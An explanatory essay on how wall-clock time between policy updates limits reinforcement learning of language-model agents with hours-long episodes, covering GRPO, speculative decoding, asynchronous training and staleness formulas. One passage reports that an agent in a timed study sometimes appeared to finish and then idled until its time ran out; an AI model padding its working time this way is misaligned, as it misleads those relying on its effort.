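# Serial wall-clock time as a limit on reinforcement learning with hours-long episodes

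## How a reinforcement learning run spends its time

Reinforcement learning trains a model by letting it attempt tasks, scoring the attempts, and changing the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers of large language models apply it after pre-training, when a model learns to predict text from a vast stored collection. They use it mainly for work with a checkable result, such as mathematics and programming, and increasingly to train agents, which are language models that work through a task over many steps, running commands or editing files and reading the output before the next step.

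An episode is one complete attempt at a task, from the first token (a word fragment, the unit of a language model's output) to the grade. Many papers call it a rollout or a trajectory. An episode on a short mathematics problem may last a minute or so, but an agent building software from a written description needs far longer. *QwenGyre* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes training at Alibaba in which the average episode took 1.93 hours. The grade usually comes only at the end, so a longer task delays everything that depends on the grade. Extra chips let more episodes run in parallel, but they do little to make any single episode finish sooner. Serial time is elapsed time that extra chips cannot shorten, because each step depends on the result of the one before. A training run has a limited amount of serial time, and long episodes use it up quickly.

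### The training loop

A run repeats the same six steps, hundreds or thousands of times.

1. A controller draws a batch of tasks from a collection. The collection holds problems, not worked solutions.
2. The model in its current state, which the field calls the policy, attempts each task, usually several times. For agents, as *ROSE* (2026) sets out the procedure, all attempts at one task start from the same state of the environment, and the model then alternates between acting and reading the result until the episode ends.
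3. A grader turns the outcome into a number, the reward. For code the grader is often a set of tests; for work that no program can check, it may be another language model.
4. The training software converts rewards into advantages, which measure how much better or worse an episode went than the model's usual attempt.
5. An optimizer changes the model's weights so that the tokens in above-average episodes become more probable and those in below-average ones less so. One such change is a policy update, and the number of graded episodes behind it is the batch size.
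6. The new weights go out to the machines that run the episodes, and the loop starts again.

Most of the time goes into running the episodes. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 86 works, cites measurements of roughly 70%, 85% and, where outputs are long, over 90% of each round. In the survey's own test, the share was 49% with fairly short answers and 58% when the answers contained longer reasoning. *PEARL* (2026) describes an experiment on repairing real software bugs in which episodes took 81.8% of the running time, even though they had four times as many GPUs (the chips that do the computing) as the updates. In the coding runs reported in *RL Systems Mind the Gap* (Chen, Cheang and Patel, 2026), the GPUs that compute updates spent between 30% and 74% of the time waiting for data.

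### Groups and advantages

Step 4 needs a baseline, since a reward of 0.6 means little until one knows what the model usually gets on that task. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced and which is now the standard method among open-source systems, takes the baseline from the model's other attempts. The model attempts the same task G times. These episodes form a group, and episode i, with reward rᵢ, receives the advantage

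Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If 4 of 16 attempts pass, with reward 1, and 12 fail, with reward 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each success gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Every token in an episode gets that episode's advantage. If all 16 attempts pass or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group, although it took just as long to run. This happens often when the tasks are too easy or too hard for the model. In one run by Chen and colleagues, every attempt succeeded on 55% of the problems.

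An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization, estimates the baseline with a second trained model. GRPO saves memory and computing by dropping that model, but it can't compute the advantage of any episode in a group until the slowest one has been graded. In the Alibaba run, which used groups of 16, the slowest episode in a group took 2.96 hours on average, an hour longer than the typical episode.

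### Why updates come one after another

The calculation in step 5 estimates how a small change in the weights would alter the current policy's expected reward, so it needs episodes from that policy. Episodes from an older version show errors that the model may no longer make and miss the ones it makes now. In the strict form of the loop, called synchronous training, each batch therefore comes from the policy that the last update produced, and the second batch cannot start until the first update is complete. *WAR* (2026) states that synchronous training makes learning more stable and debugging easier, but leaves machines idle while the slowest episodes finish.

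*DeepSeekMath* reports an early test of how much fresh episodes help. It compares two ways of training a small model (1.3 billion parameters) on its own correct answers, using answers generated either by the model as it stood at the start or by the model as it stood at that moment in training. The two versions did about equally well early on, as one would expect when their data hardly differed, but the version with fresh answers later did clearly better. The test doesn't show how much harm comes from using answers that are only a few updates old.

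Pre-training is also sequential, because each update starts from the weights the previous one produced. But its text exists before the run begins and does not depend on the model, so the next batch is always ready. The time between updates is therefore all computation, which more chips can shorten up to a point. A reinforcement learning run has to produce its data as it goes. If that involves a compiler, a test suite and several hundred model responses in a row, the next update cannot start until they have all finished.

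### The synchronous limit

Gholipour and colleagues write the length of a synchronous run as a sum over its rounds, where each round adds the time for episodes, grading, the update and the transfer of new weights. Counting the grading as part of the episode and the transfer as part of the update gives a simple bound:

number of updates ≤ run length / (episode time + update time)

With episodes of several hours, the update time is small enough to leave out for a first estimate. A run of 90 days has 2,160 hours. (Developers think in months here and not in years, because a run that went on for years would finish behind newer models.)

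| Length of one episode | Updates per day | Most updates in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 144 | 12,960 |
| 1 hour | 24 | 2,160 |
| 8 hours | 3 | 270 |
| 24 hours | 1 | 90 |
| 1 week | 1 in 7 days | about 12 |

The formula does not include the number of chips. A developer with ten times the hardware could run ten times as many episodes in each round, but would still complete 270 rounds of eight-hour tasks in 90 days.

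Training on mathematics and short programming problems belongs near the top of the table. *SortedRL* (2026) reports an episode stage of 15 to 20 minutes per round for a strong reasoning model of 32 billion parameters. The Alibaba run belongs between the second and third rows, and research tasks belong lower still. *KLong* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent trained to reproduce the results of machine-learning papers, which can take more than 12 hours per attempt.

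Real synchronous runs fall short of these figures, often by a lot, because a round lasts as long as its slowest episode. Wang and colleagues also timed a baseline in which all the GPUs alternate between running episodes and computing updates. It took 23.23 hours to complete twelve updates in three rounds of four, so a round lasted about 7.7 hours, four times as long as the average episode. Slow episodes explain part of that, since the slowest episode ran for four hours or more in nearly a tenth of the groups. Queueing probably explains much of the rest, because a round needed 2,048 episodes and Alibaba's own system, on the same number of machines, could run only 1,152 at once.

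The table is too strict in assuming one update per round, because a developer can divide a round's episodes into several smaller batches and make an update from each. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper on a Chinese reasoning model, describes an example. Training the first version, R1-Zero, took 10,400 updates in about 198 hours, or one every 69 seconds. Updates could come that often because most didn't have to wait for new answers, which could run to tens of thousands of tokens. Each round produced 8,192 answers, which the software split into 16 batches, so there were about 650 rounds of roughly 18 minutes each. When the last batch of a round was used, the model had already been updated fifteen times since writing those answers. Splitting rounds therefore allows more updates, though the later ones use somewhat stale episodes, and the limit still applies to the number of rounds of fresh episodes.

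At 18 minutes a round, 650 rounds take about eight days. At eight hours a round they would take 217 days, and at 24 hours, 650 days. But an agent can learn something useful in fewer rounds. The largest model in the Alibaba work raised its score on a test of building whole software repositories from 52.5% to 58.5% in 48 updates.

### Cost per reward and delay per reward

People who expect long tasks to hold back AI training tend to make two arguments together. The first is that a longer episode takes more computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), so each FLOP yields less reward information. The second is that a longer episode takes more elapsed time, so each reward arrives later. Dwarkesh Patel, in a 2025 essay on his Dwarkesh Podcast site, argued that an agent would have to do two hours of computer work "before we can even see if it did it right", and added that the images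 and video involved need more computation. In April 2026 he announced an essay contest, *Blog prize for the big questions about AI*, with a question that starts with the delay (many days of work before a grade) and ends with the lower reward per FLOP. In his answer to that question, *Why hasn't longer-horizon training slowed AI progress?*, Goedecke also writes in a single sentence that harder tasks take longer and need more FLOP.

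Compute and elapsed time often rise together, but one can increase without the other. An agent that starts a forty-minute test suite and waits for it uses almost no compute while waiting, but its reward arrives forty minutes later. Sixteen attempts at a task use about twice as much compute as eight, but with enough machines they take hardly any longer. A developer with more money can buy chips to run episodes that need more compute, but an eight-hour episode will still take close to eight hours.

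*IsoCompute Playbook* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) measures the size of a run in episodes and factors it as C = B × n × M, where B is the number of tasks in a batch, n the number of attempts at each task and M the number of updates. The episodes in a batch can run in parallel, but the updates must happen one after another. A run of 1,000 updates with 512 episodes each and a run of 100 updates with 5,120 episodes each both total 512,000 episodes and use about the same amount of compute. If an episode lasts an hour, the first run needs at least 1,000 hours and the second at least 100. In the paper's experiments, parallel and sequential compute were not simply interchangeable. Larger budgets favored more attempts per task, up to a ceiling, but a run still needed enough updates to do well. The models were small, at 4 to 8 billion parameters, and the rewards were only right or wrong.

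Serial time concerns only the delay, and Vladimir Nesov makes that argument on its own in a short comment on the forum LessWrong. He writes that slow episodes raise batch sizes and reduce the number of updates that fit into a few months. If the hardware stays busy and produces episodes at the same overall rate, more of them accumulate between updates, so the batches grow.

### Ways around the limit

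A developer can shorten the episode in real time by generating tokens faster, speeding up the tools the agent uses, or cutting the task short. Liu and colleagues cut the task short because they judged training on complete 12-hour attempts infeasible. They stopped every attempt at a time limit, for example two hours, and lengthened the limit in stages. By the formula above, a two-hour limit allows 1,080 rounds in 90 days instead of 180. This stage of training raised the average score on reproducing research papers by 6.67 points. It relied on a grader that could give partial credit for unfinished work, which many tasks lack.

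Another option is asynchronous training, in which episodes keep running while the weights change and each update uses whichever groups have finished. For its largest model, Alibaba combined some of this overlap with several updates per round and completed 48 updates in 75.42 hours, compared with 91.47 hours when all the GPUs alternated between episodes and updates. The faster run averaged one update about every 1.6 hours, although the slowest episode in most groups took at least four hours.

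The remaining option is to make fewer, better updates. A batch of 5,000 episodes averages out more of the luck in individual attempts than a batch of 500, so the direction of each update is more reliable and the optimizer can take a larger step. The extra episodes add little delay if there are enough machines to run them in parallel, but the developer uses more FLOP per update to save time.

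## What determines how long one episode takes

As *PEARL* points out, an agent's writing and its tool calls depend on one another within an episode, so their times add up:

episode time = (tokens written ÷ tokens per second) + tool time + start-up + queueing and retries

The tokens include the reasoning that the model writes before it acts. Tool time is the time the environment takes to run a command, test or search. Start-up is the time it takes to create that environment, usually a container or virtual machine with the required software. Queueing happens when there are more episodes than the machines can run at once, and a retry repeats work after a crash.

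The split of an episode's time between the model, its tools and start-up varies a lot, so the benefit of faster chips depends on the kind of task. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) timed agents working under a fixed time budget and found that tools took 54% to 73% of the elapsed time, depending on the model. In *AgentCgroup* (2026), which followed coding agents through 144 tasks, the model took 40–45% of the time, tools 13–24% and start-up 31–48%. Start-up happens once per episode, so its share should shrink as tasks get longer. *AutoForge* (2025) trained agents in a simulated environment and found that the model took about six times as long as the environment, though that figure includes policy updates. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), who trained agents to do research on the web, also found that generation took most of the time once the context (everything the model has to keep in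 view) grew long.

### A worked example

Suppose an agent writes 300,000 tokens and makes 400 tool calls. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* reports that Qwen-397B, a large open model, completed 6.1 steps a minute and spent 4.5 seconds of each step generating. That leaves a little over 5 seconds per step for the tool, compared with about 6 for the smaller models in the test. At 6 seconds each, 400 tool calls take 40 minutes. Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* lists the generation speeds of public services in late 2026.

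| Model | Tokens per second | Writing 300,000 tokens | With 40 minutes of tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (max) | 165 | 30 min | 1 h 10 min |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 94 | 53 min | 1 h 33 min |
| GPT-6 Astra (max) | 67 | 75 min | 1 h 55 min |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 30 | 167 min | 3 h 27 min |

A developer can run its own model faster or slower than this in training, and different models would need different numbers of tokens for the same job. The estimate of tool time is the least certain part. If 20 of the 400 calls each start a five-minute test suite, the episode grows by 100 minutes. This is plausible because test runs took up most of the command-line time for one of the two models in *AgentCgroup* and almost half for the other. Each request also has a delay before the first token appears, which the leaderboard lists as 3.2 seconds for Kimi K3.1 Pro, or 21 minutes over 400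 calls.

The infrastructure around the tools adds less time. In *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Graviet, Pešut and colleagues (2026) ran the same 150 simple commands on four kinds of platform. They work at Daytona, which sells such environments. The sequence took 23 to 43 seconds, including start-up, so 400 commands would take a minute or two. The time from requesting an environment to running the first command differed by a factor of up to 110 between platforms, but on a heavier workload the gap between the hosted service and the virtual machine narrowed to a factor of 1.9. Failures are a bigger worry, because an episode that crashes after 90 minutes and starts again loses those 90 minutes. Graviet and colleagues also cite production records in which, when things went wrong, slow downloads and overloaded disks made container resets take most of the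 episode time.

### Why one episode cannot use many chips

A model writes one token at a time, and each new token becomes part of the input for the next, so the model can't start a token until it has finished the one before. To produce a token, the model sends its input through a stack of layers in order, and each layer multiplies what it receives by its own weights. The chip has to read all these weights from its memory again for every token. It also has to read the cache, which stores intermediate results for all the earlier tokens in the episode so that the model doesn't have to recompute them.

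The arithmetic for a single token is small compared with all this reading, so memory sets the pace:

time per token ≥ (bytes of weights used + bytes of cache) ÷ memory bandwidth

If a model's chips must read 100 gigabytes of weights from memory for each token and can read 10 terabytes a second, each token takes at least 10 milliseconds. The episode then runs at no more than 100 tokens a second, however fast the chips calculate.

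Tensor parallelism lets several chips share the work of reading the model's weights. Each chip holds a slice of every layer, and all the chips read and multiply their slices at once. But they must exchange results before the next layer can begin, which happens many times per token. Splitting the work saves time if the links between chips are very fast, but over an ordinary data-center network the exchanges would take longer than the reading time saved. So a developer can usefully spread one token stream over the chips in a server or a rack, and the thousands of other chips in the building can only run other episodes.

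Long episodes slow down as the cache grows. Yang and colleagues measured a 30-billion-parameter model with context windows from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. Tool time grew roughly in proportion to episode length, but generation time grew faster, because reading the cache came to take up most of the time spent on each token. Some of their research episodes passed 256,000 tokens. An agent that uses 300,000 tokens and the output of 400 tool calls is well into this range unless it discards some of its history, so the times in the table are probably too low.

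### More episodes at once, each of them slower

Since reading the weights takes most of the time, it makes sense to use each read for more than one episode. The chips read a layer once and apply it to the next token of every episode they are running. Only the caches are separate. Suppose each episode has a cache of 2 gigabytes, with the same 100 gigabytes of weights and 10 terabytes a second as before, and ignore the arithmetic:

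| Episodes at once | Tokens per second, each | Tokens per second, total | Time to write 300,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98 | 98 | 51 min |
| 50 | 50 | 2,500 | 1 h 40 min |
| 200 | 20 | 4,000 | 4 h 10 min |

Running 50 episodes at once instead of 1 produces 25 times the output and halves the speed of each episode's writing. Going from 50 to 200 adds 60% to the output and makes each episode's writing take two and a half times as long. A developer short of chips will still want the second increase because it reduces the chip time per token, but one short of time should run fewer episodes at once.

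Customers face a similar choice between speed and price. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page, the model's fast mode is up to 2.5 times as fast and costs twice as much per token. If a developer could buy speed for training on the same terms, it would pay twice as much per token and generate up to 2.5 times as many tokens in each hour of an episode, which looks worthwhile for a run with a deadline.

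### Models too large for their hardware

Nesov has argued on LessWrong that this trade-off can become a hard limit on training. The argument depends on how much memory is available in a group of tightly linked chips, called a scale-up domain or scale-up world. Nvidia's older servers link eight chips, with roughly 0.6 to 1.4 terabytes of memory between them. Its newer racks link 72, with 14 or 20 terabytes. The weights and the caches of all running episodes have to fit in that memory, and Nesov's rule of thumb is that the weights should take up no more than half of it.

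A developer whose model is too big for one group has two bad options. It can leave little room for caches, so each group runs only a few episodes and every token becomes expensive, or it can split the model across several groups and accept slow links between them. Nesov regards this as mostly a cost problem for a company that only serves customers. But in training, generation may be so slow that too few updates fit into "3 months or however long it needs to take". Buying more of the same hardware doesn't help, because the extra groups would run more episodes at the same low speed.

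In the worked example, the episode takes 115 minutes at 67 tokens a second, so at most about 1,130 synchronous rounds fit in 90 days. At 20 tokens a second, it takes 290 minutes, and at most about 450 rounds fit.

Three Qwen models on the leaderboard suggest that a large model on suitable hardware is only modestly slower than a small one. The one with 35 billion parameters runs at 133 tokens a second, the one with 397 billion at 59, and the one with 2.4 trillion at 39. The largest has nearly 70 times as many parameters as the smallest, but the smallest is only 3.4 times as fast. This is weak evidence, because the models belong to different generations, may run on different hardware, and use only a small part of their weights for each token. Nesov's worry is about unsuitable hardware, and he concedes that developers can make do with splitting a model across dozens of servers.

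The newer racks have relaxed the limit, though perhaps not for long. Developers don't publish the sizes of their largest models, but Nesov guesses 10 to 20 trillion parameters for those of 2026. At one byte per parameter, the weights of such a model would fill most of a 14-terabyte rack or exceed its capacity. Storing each weight in four bits would halve the memory they need.

### What makes episodes shorter

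Chips with faster memory reduce the minimum time per token, but developers have tended to use such gains to run larger models. Nesov expects the models of 2031 to be only slightly faster than today's. Weaker models already reach very high speeds. Nemotron 3.5 Super VL writes 428 tokens a second but scores 14 on Artificial Analysis's index of ability, on which the best models score about 60.

Speculative decoding generates more tokens per read of the large model's weights. A small draft model proposes the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. Checking four tokens needs about as much memory traffic as generating one, so every correct proposal saves time. A rejection rule ensures that the accepted text has exactly the same distribution as text from the large model alone, which matters because training depends on episodes from the current policy.

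Iso, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding*, tested the method at NVIDIA on an 8-billion-parameter model learning mathematics. Generation time per round fell from 100 to 56.6 seconds when training began from the base model, and from 133.6 to 87 seconds when it began from a model that already reasoned at length. Whole rounds, including updates, ran 1.41 and 1.35 times as fast, and accuracy followed the same course as without the draft model. The speedup was 1.24 times in an asynchronous run, where much of the generation already overlapped with the updates. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) reports that in large-scale runs generation was about twice as fast and training overall 1.7 times as fast, with the draft model continually retrained to match the changing policy. *Beat the long tail* (2025) used the most guesses on the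 hardest and longest problems and cut episode time by over 30%. The largest speedups, about 3.5 times for generation and 2.5 times overall, come from a simulation by Iso and colleagues of a 235-billion-parameter model on 2,048 GPUs.

In the NVIDIA tests, three guesses at a time worked best, and seven slowed the reasoning model to 0.71 times its normal speed. A method that needs less computation, guessing by matching repeated text, also slowed training, even though the large model accepted many of the guesses. Checking guesses takes arithmetic, and a chip running hundreds of episodes has little capacity to spare for it, unlike a chip running only a few. *BubbleSpec* (2026) notes that methods with a draft model lose much of their advantage at the high concurrency typical of training. A speedup of 1.5 to 2 times from speculative decoding therefore seems a fair expectation for generation, with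 less for an agent's whole episode, since the NVIDIA tests involved no lengthy tool calls.

An agent can also delegate parts of its work to sub-agents that run at the same time. If the agent in the example gave half of its 300,000 tokens to five sub-agents in equal shares, the longest chain would be 180,000 tokens, and at 67 tokens a second the writing would take 45 minutes instead of 75. This works only when the parts can be done independently. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page by the AI evaluation organisation METR, gives an example of each case. Many workers can search ten million words together, but in debugging a complex system each fix reveals the next problem. METR doesn't count the first kind as a long task, so sub-agents help least with the tasks that matter most here.

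Another way to save time is to do less work. Yang and colleagues split long research episodes into chunks and carried over only the question, the initial plan and the last few turns of reasoning. Training was about twice as fast, and the results were close to those from training on full episodes. Better agents may also need fewer steps. In OpenAI's simulations on a test of computer use, GPT-6 Astra took about 40 minutes per task and scored 72.6%, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol took about 75 minutes and scored 65.7%.

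An agent may spend part of an episode doing nothing useful. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked agents to work for set periods on 222 tasks. Astra ran about 12 times as long when asked for the longest period as when asked for the shortest, but its score rose on only 23% of the tasks. In 14 of the 158 runs that could be classified, it appeared to finish and then slept until the time was up. A shorter limit would have done little harm to scores in most cases, but on one computer-use task, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 36% when asked to work for 15 minutes and 100% when asked to work for an hour.

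### Time that faster inference cannot remove

None of these methods speeds up the outside processes an agent has to wait for, such as a compiler run. An agent trying to improve a machine-learning model has to train one to see whether its idea worked. Other tasks require waiting for a cell culture to grow, or for a colleague to approve a design, which may not happen until the next day.

Engineers can still reduce some environment time. RLinf's *Accelerating the “ImageNet Moment” of Embodied AI* (2026) describes a household-robot simulator that took 1,028.7 milliseconds per step, of which the model accounted for only 12 to 16. The developers cut this to 41.2 milliseconds. Turning off displays and sensor images that the model never used made the system 4.8 times as fast, and skipping the frames between the model's decisions made it another 3.3 times as fast. Better scheduling accounted for the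 rest of the speedup. Simulation can also replace people. In *AutoForge*, another language model plays the customer, so the agent doesn't wait for a human to reply, but it learns to deal with simulated customers. Both methods require a computer to imitate the real thing well enough, which rules out much laboratory work.

Amdahl's law gives the limit on what faster generation can do. If generation takes up a share p of the episode and becomes s times as fast, the whole episode becomes

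1 ÷ (p/s + 1 − p)

times as fast. Consider an eight-hour episode with four hours of generation and four hours of tools.

| Generation speed-up | Episode time | Overall speed-up | Most synchronous rounds in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 8 h | 1 | 270 |
| 2 times | 6 h | 1.33 | 360 |
| 4 times | 5 h | 1.6 | 432 |
| 10 times | 4.4 h | 1.82 | 490 |
| instant | 4 h | 2 | 540 |

Doubling generation speed saves two hours, and further speedups can save at most two more in total. At ten times the original speed, tools take up 91% of the episode, so a developer would save more time by speeding up the test suite.

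*Timely Machine* (2026) describes agents by the ratio m of tool time to generation time. Under the law, even instant generation can speed up an episode by a factor of at most (1 + m)/m. This limit is 1.8 for Qwen-397B in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, which spent 55% of its time on tools, and 1.4 for the smallest model in that test, which spent 70%. It is about 7 in *AutoForge*, where the environment takes little time. An agent can exceed the limit by doing other work while a long job runs, if that work doesn't depend on the job's result.

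### Human hours and episode hours

Task length and episode length are different quantities, so an eight-hour task may not take an eight-hour episode. METR's time horizons, for example, measure a task's difficulty by the hours a skilled person needs to complete it. METR (2026) stresses that they do not measure how long an AI can work independently. METR also says that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, largely because agents take fewer actions. They look fewer things up and often write a program in one go.

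Agents can be very quick when left to work at their own pace. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also ran their 222 tasks without any time request, and the median run took 13 minutes for Fable 5.1, 10 for Astra and 6 for Sol. Many of those tasks were short questions, but others involved rebuilding whole programs or reproducing research. If an agent works four times as fast as a person, a task that takes it eight hours would take a person about 32.

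The ratio of human time to agent time varies by task, because an agent thinks and types faster than a person but saves much less time on waiting. Suppose a job takes a person eight hours, including two hours of builds and tests. An agent that does the other six hours' work ten times as fast, and runs the same builds and tests, finishes in 2.6 hours, about three times as fast overall. If the job is to start a 24-hour experiment and write up the result, the agent and the person both need a little over 24 hours.

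## Running episodes in parallel and updating without waiting

Synchronous updates wait for the slowest episode, and a large batch nearly always contains a slow one, called a straggler. If 1% of episodes take several times as long as the rest, a group of 16 has a 15% chance of including at least one of them, and a batch of 1,024 is practically certain to. The conference slides for *AReaL*, a training system described below, show a batch of ten-minute episodes with a single two-hour one, which leaves the chips that finish after ten minutes idle for another hour and fifty minutes.

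Episode lengths vary widely in practice. In *RollPacker*, Gao, Zhao and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics, programming and tasks graded by another language model. Three quarters of the answers stopped within about 1,100 tokens, but the longest reached the 16,000-token limit, which was 25 to 32 times the median length. When the model acts as an agent, delays in its environment add to the episode's time. *RollArt* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a production run at Alibaba on more than 3,000 GPUs, in which the episode with the most turns in a round had over 40 times the average number. Environment failures also delay a batch. In a smaller test on software repair, a round took 366 seconds on average when everything worked and 513 when some environments failed to start in time.

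### Discarding, resuming and regrouping

The crudest fix is to start more episodes than the update needs and discard any that are unfinished when the batch is full. Chen and colleagues did this in one coding run and discarded 60% of the episodes they started. In a test of RollArt on mathematics problems, Gao and colleagues started 36 groups of 12 episodes when the update needed 32 groups of 8. They started 69% more episodes than needed, and the episode stage ran 1.62 times as fast. The method also discards episodes from slow tasks more often than from quick ones, which skews what the model learns.

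*APRIL* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) requests 512 episodes for a batch of 256, stops as soon as 256 have finished, and stores the partial ones. The next round resumes those before starting any new ones. With models of 4 and 8 billion parameters learning mathematics, this raised tokens generated per second by 24% to 44% under GRPO, and by 8% to 11% under a variant called DAPO. Final accuracy was about the same or somewhat higher. The training is no longer strictly synchronous, though, because a resumed episode begins under old weights and ends under newer ones. About 40% of the tokens in a typical later batch came from the stored partial episodes.

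No episode in these tests used more than five versions of the policy. Longer tasks could easily use more. If every episode takes eight hours and a round ends every hour, each episode spans eight rounds.

Resuming an agent is also harder than resuming a written answer. When Chen and colleagues tried it on software repair, they had to keep each agent's container running between rounds, with its files half edited, and they counted the episode as failed if the container crashed before the next round. The updated model then had to continue from edits it might not have made. They suspect this contributed to the low success rate in that run.

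In RollPacker, Gao and colleagues reorder the tasks, so every episode still comes from the current policy. An ordinary update needs 8 attempts at each of 128 tasks. The system starts 10 attempts at each of 160 tasks and keeps the first 8 attempts at the first 128 tasks to finish. The other 32 tasks go into a queue. After four rounds, the queue holds 128 slow tasks, and the system runs them in one long round that lets every attempt finish.

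This reordering alone made training 1.30 times as fast for a 7-billion-parameter model with answers of up to 8,000 tokens, and 2.21 times as fast for a 32-billion-parameter model with answers of up to 32,000. Further changes, such as grading some answers while others were still being generated, raised the total speedup to between 2.03 and 2.56 times. Scores throughout training were almost the same as in ordinary synchronous training.

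Separating short tasks from long ones helps only if the collection contains both. If every task takes about eight hours, even the shortest rounds take that long.

### Changing the weights in mid-episode

Fully asynchronous systems have no rounds. Some chips continuously run episodes, others (the trainer) continuously compute updates, and a queue connects the two. When an episode ends, another starts in its place, and the trainer takes a batch from the queue as soon as a full one is ready.

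*PipelineRL* (Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2025) added "in-flight weight updates". After each policy update, the chips running episodes pause briefly, load the new weights and continue from the next token. An episode can therefore end under a policy many updates newer than the one it began under. After a switch, the cache still holds intermediate results from the old weights. PipelineRL keeps it because recomputing it takes time and, in the developers' tests, brought the output only slightly closer to that of the new policy. *AReaL* (Fu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) discards the cache and rebuilds it with the new weights.

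PipelineRL trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics using 128 GPUs and reached the same reward about twice as fast as a conventional system that made 32 updates per round. A conventional system with 64 updates per round would have wasted less time, but its training broke down. This speedup over the 32-update system is approximate because Piché and colleagues estimated the conventional system's speed partly from smaller set-ups.

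Other developers report gains of similar size. Fu and colleagues report a speedup of up to 2.77 times over synchronous systems with the same number of GPUs. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on an openly documented language model, gives a gain of up to four times from in-flight updates, with no loss of accuracy. For *DORA* (2026), which runs episodes from several policy versions side by side, Gholipour and colleagues list an overall speedup of 2.12 times for a 560-billion-parameter model on 4,096 chips. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2026) reports tests at ByteDance in which each update took 26 seconds with asynchronous training and 97 with synchronous training. These figures can't be used to rank the systems because the baselines differ too much.

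RollArt applies the idea to agents, whose episodes can delay one another at every turn, not just at the end. In a simpler design, the software collects replies from all environments before the model takes its next turn, so each turn takes as long as the slowest environment. RollArt lets each episode proceed independently. When Gao and colleagues added artificial delays averaging 10 seconds a turn, this approach was 1.23 times as fast as the simpler design if the delays varied little and 2.27 times as fast if they varied a lot. The whole system reduced the time per update by a factor of 2.05 compared with a strengthened synchronous baseline, and by a factor of 1.31 compared with AReaL's method, which the team reimplemented in its own software.

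All these systems save time by using chips that would otherwise sit idle. Piché and colleagues acknowledge that the advantage shrinks when chips are plentiful, because learning speed then depends on how quickly one episode runs and how long the environment takes to respond. The policy may also change many times before a long episode ends.

### Staleness from first principles

Staleness, or lag, is the number of policy updates between the start of an episode and its use in training. If an episode takes two hours and the trainer makes an update every ten minutes, the policy has changed 12 times by the time the grade arrives. Leaving aside any wait after the episode ends,

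staleness ≈ episode time / update interval

Piché and colleagues use the same ratio, rounded up, as the maximum lag in PipelineRL. With in-flight updates, only the first token of an episode has that much lag, and the last has almost none. Li and colleagues average the lag over all the tokens, which gives about half the maximum for an episode generated at a steady pace. The figures below give the lag of the first token.

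The ratio also fixes how many episodes have to run at once. To make an update every I minutes from a batch of B episodes, the system must finish B episodes every I minutes. If each one takes T minutes, the number in progress is

C = B × T / I

This relation is Little's law from queueing theory. Rearranged, it gives T / I = C / B, so a developer can calculate the lag from the concurrency and the batch size. With 6,000 episodes in progress and batches of 1,000, the lag is 6. Adding chips to run another 6,000 episodes at once doubles both the update frequency and the lag, if the trainer can keep up.

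Many systems put a cap on staleness, and with long episodes a tight cap limits the number of updates. AReaL's rule allows a new episode to start only if

⌊(N − 1) / B⌋ ≤ i + η

where N counts all the episodes started so far, including the new one, i is the number of updates made so far, and η is the largest permitted staleness. After i updates the trainer has used iB episodes, so at most (η + 1)B others can be running or waiting. If they all take the same time, no more than η + 1 batches can finish in the length of one episode, and therefore

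number of updates ≤ (η + 1) × run length / episode time

Setting η = 0 gives the synchronous limit again. A 90-day run with eight-hour episodes allows 270 updates at η = 0, 540 at η = 1 and 2,430 at η = 8. Fu and colleagues warn that a small η slows generation when some episodes are extremely long, and recommend a large one.

Some recent systems nevertheless use a cap of one. *Motif 3* (2026), a technical report on a language model, describes such a limit, and RollArt stops and discards any episode that began more than one version ago. Under that rule, an episode has to finish within about two update intervals. Gao and colleagues found that raising the cap to as much as 6 sped up updates by at most a factor of 1.22, but updates in those tests took only minutes. In the production run, also with a cap of one, the longest round lasted 1.5 hours, and the trainer spent up to 62% of a round waiting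 for enough episodes.

### Adding groups and the queue

The simple ratio leaves out two delays: the wait for the slowest episode in a GRPO group, and the finished group's wait in the queue. Dong, Goel and Yu (2026), in *Predicting and Controlling Staleness in Fully Asynchronous RL Training*, derive a formula for each part. They work at Applied Compute, a company that trains models by reinforcement learning. Their formulas use these quantities:

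- C is the concurrency, the number of episodes running at once.
- B is the batch size, in episodes.
- M is the tail multiplier, the expected length of the longest episode in a group divided by the mean length.
- ρ is the rate at which the system generates tokens divided by the rate at which the trainer can process them. Below 1, the trainer waits for episodes. Above 1, episodes wait for the trainer.
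- q is the capacity of the queue divided by the batch size.

The staleness that builds up before a group enters the queue is

C × M / (B × max(1, ρ))

If the chips generate v tokens a second in total, each of the C episodes gets v / C. If the mean episode has L tokens and the longest in a group has M × L on average, the group takes C × M × L / v seconds. An update uses B × L tokens, so when generation is the slower side, a new batch is ready every B × L / v seconds. Dividing the group's time by the time per batch gives C × M / B updates while the group runs. When the trainer is the slower side, updates come ρ times further apart than the supply of episodes would allow, so fewer of them happen during an episode.

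The staleness added in the queue is

ρ, if ρ is below 1

(2q + ρ − 1) / (2ρ), if ρ is above 1

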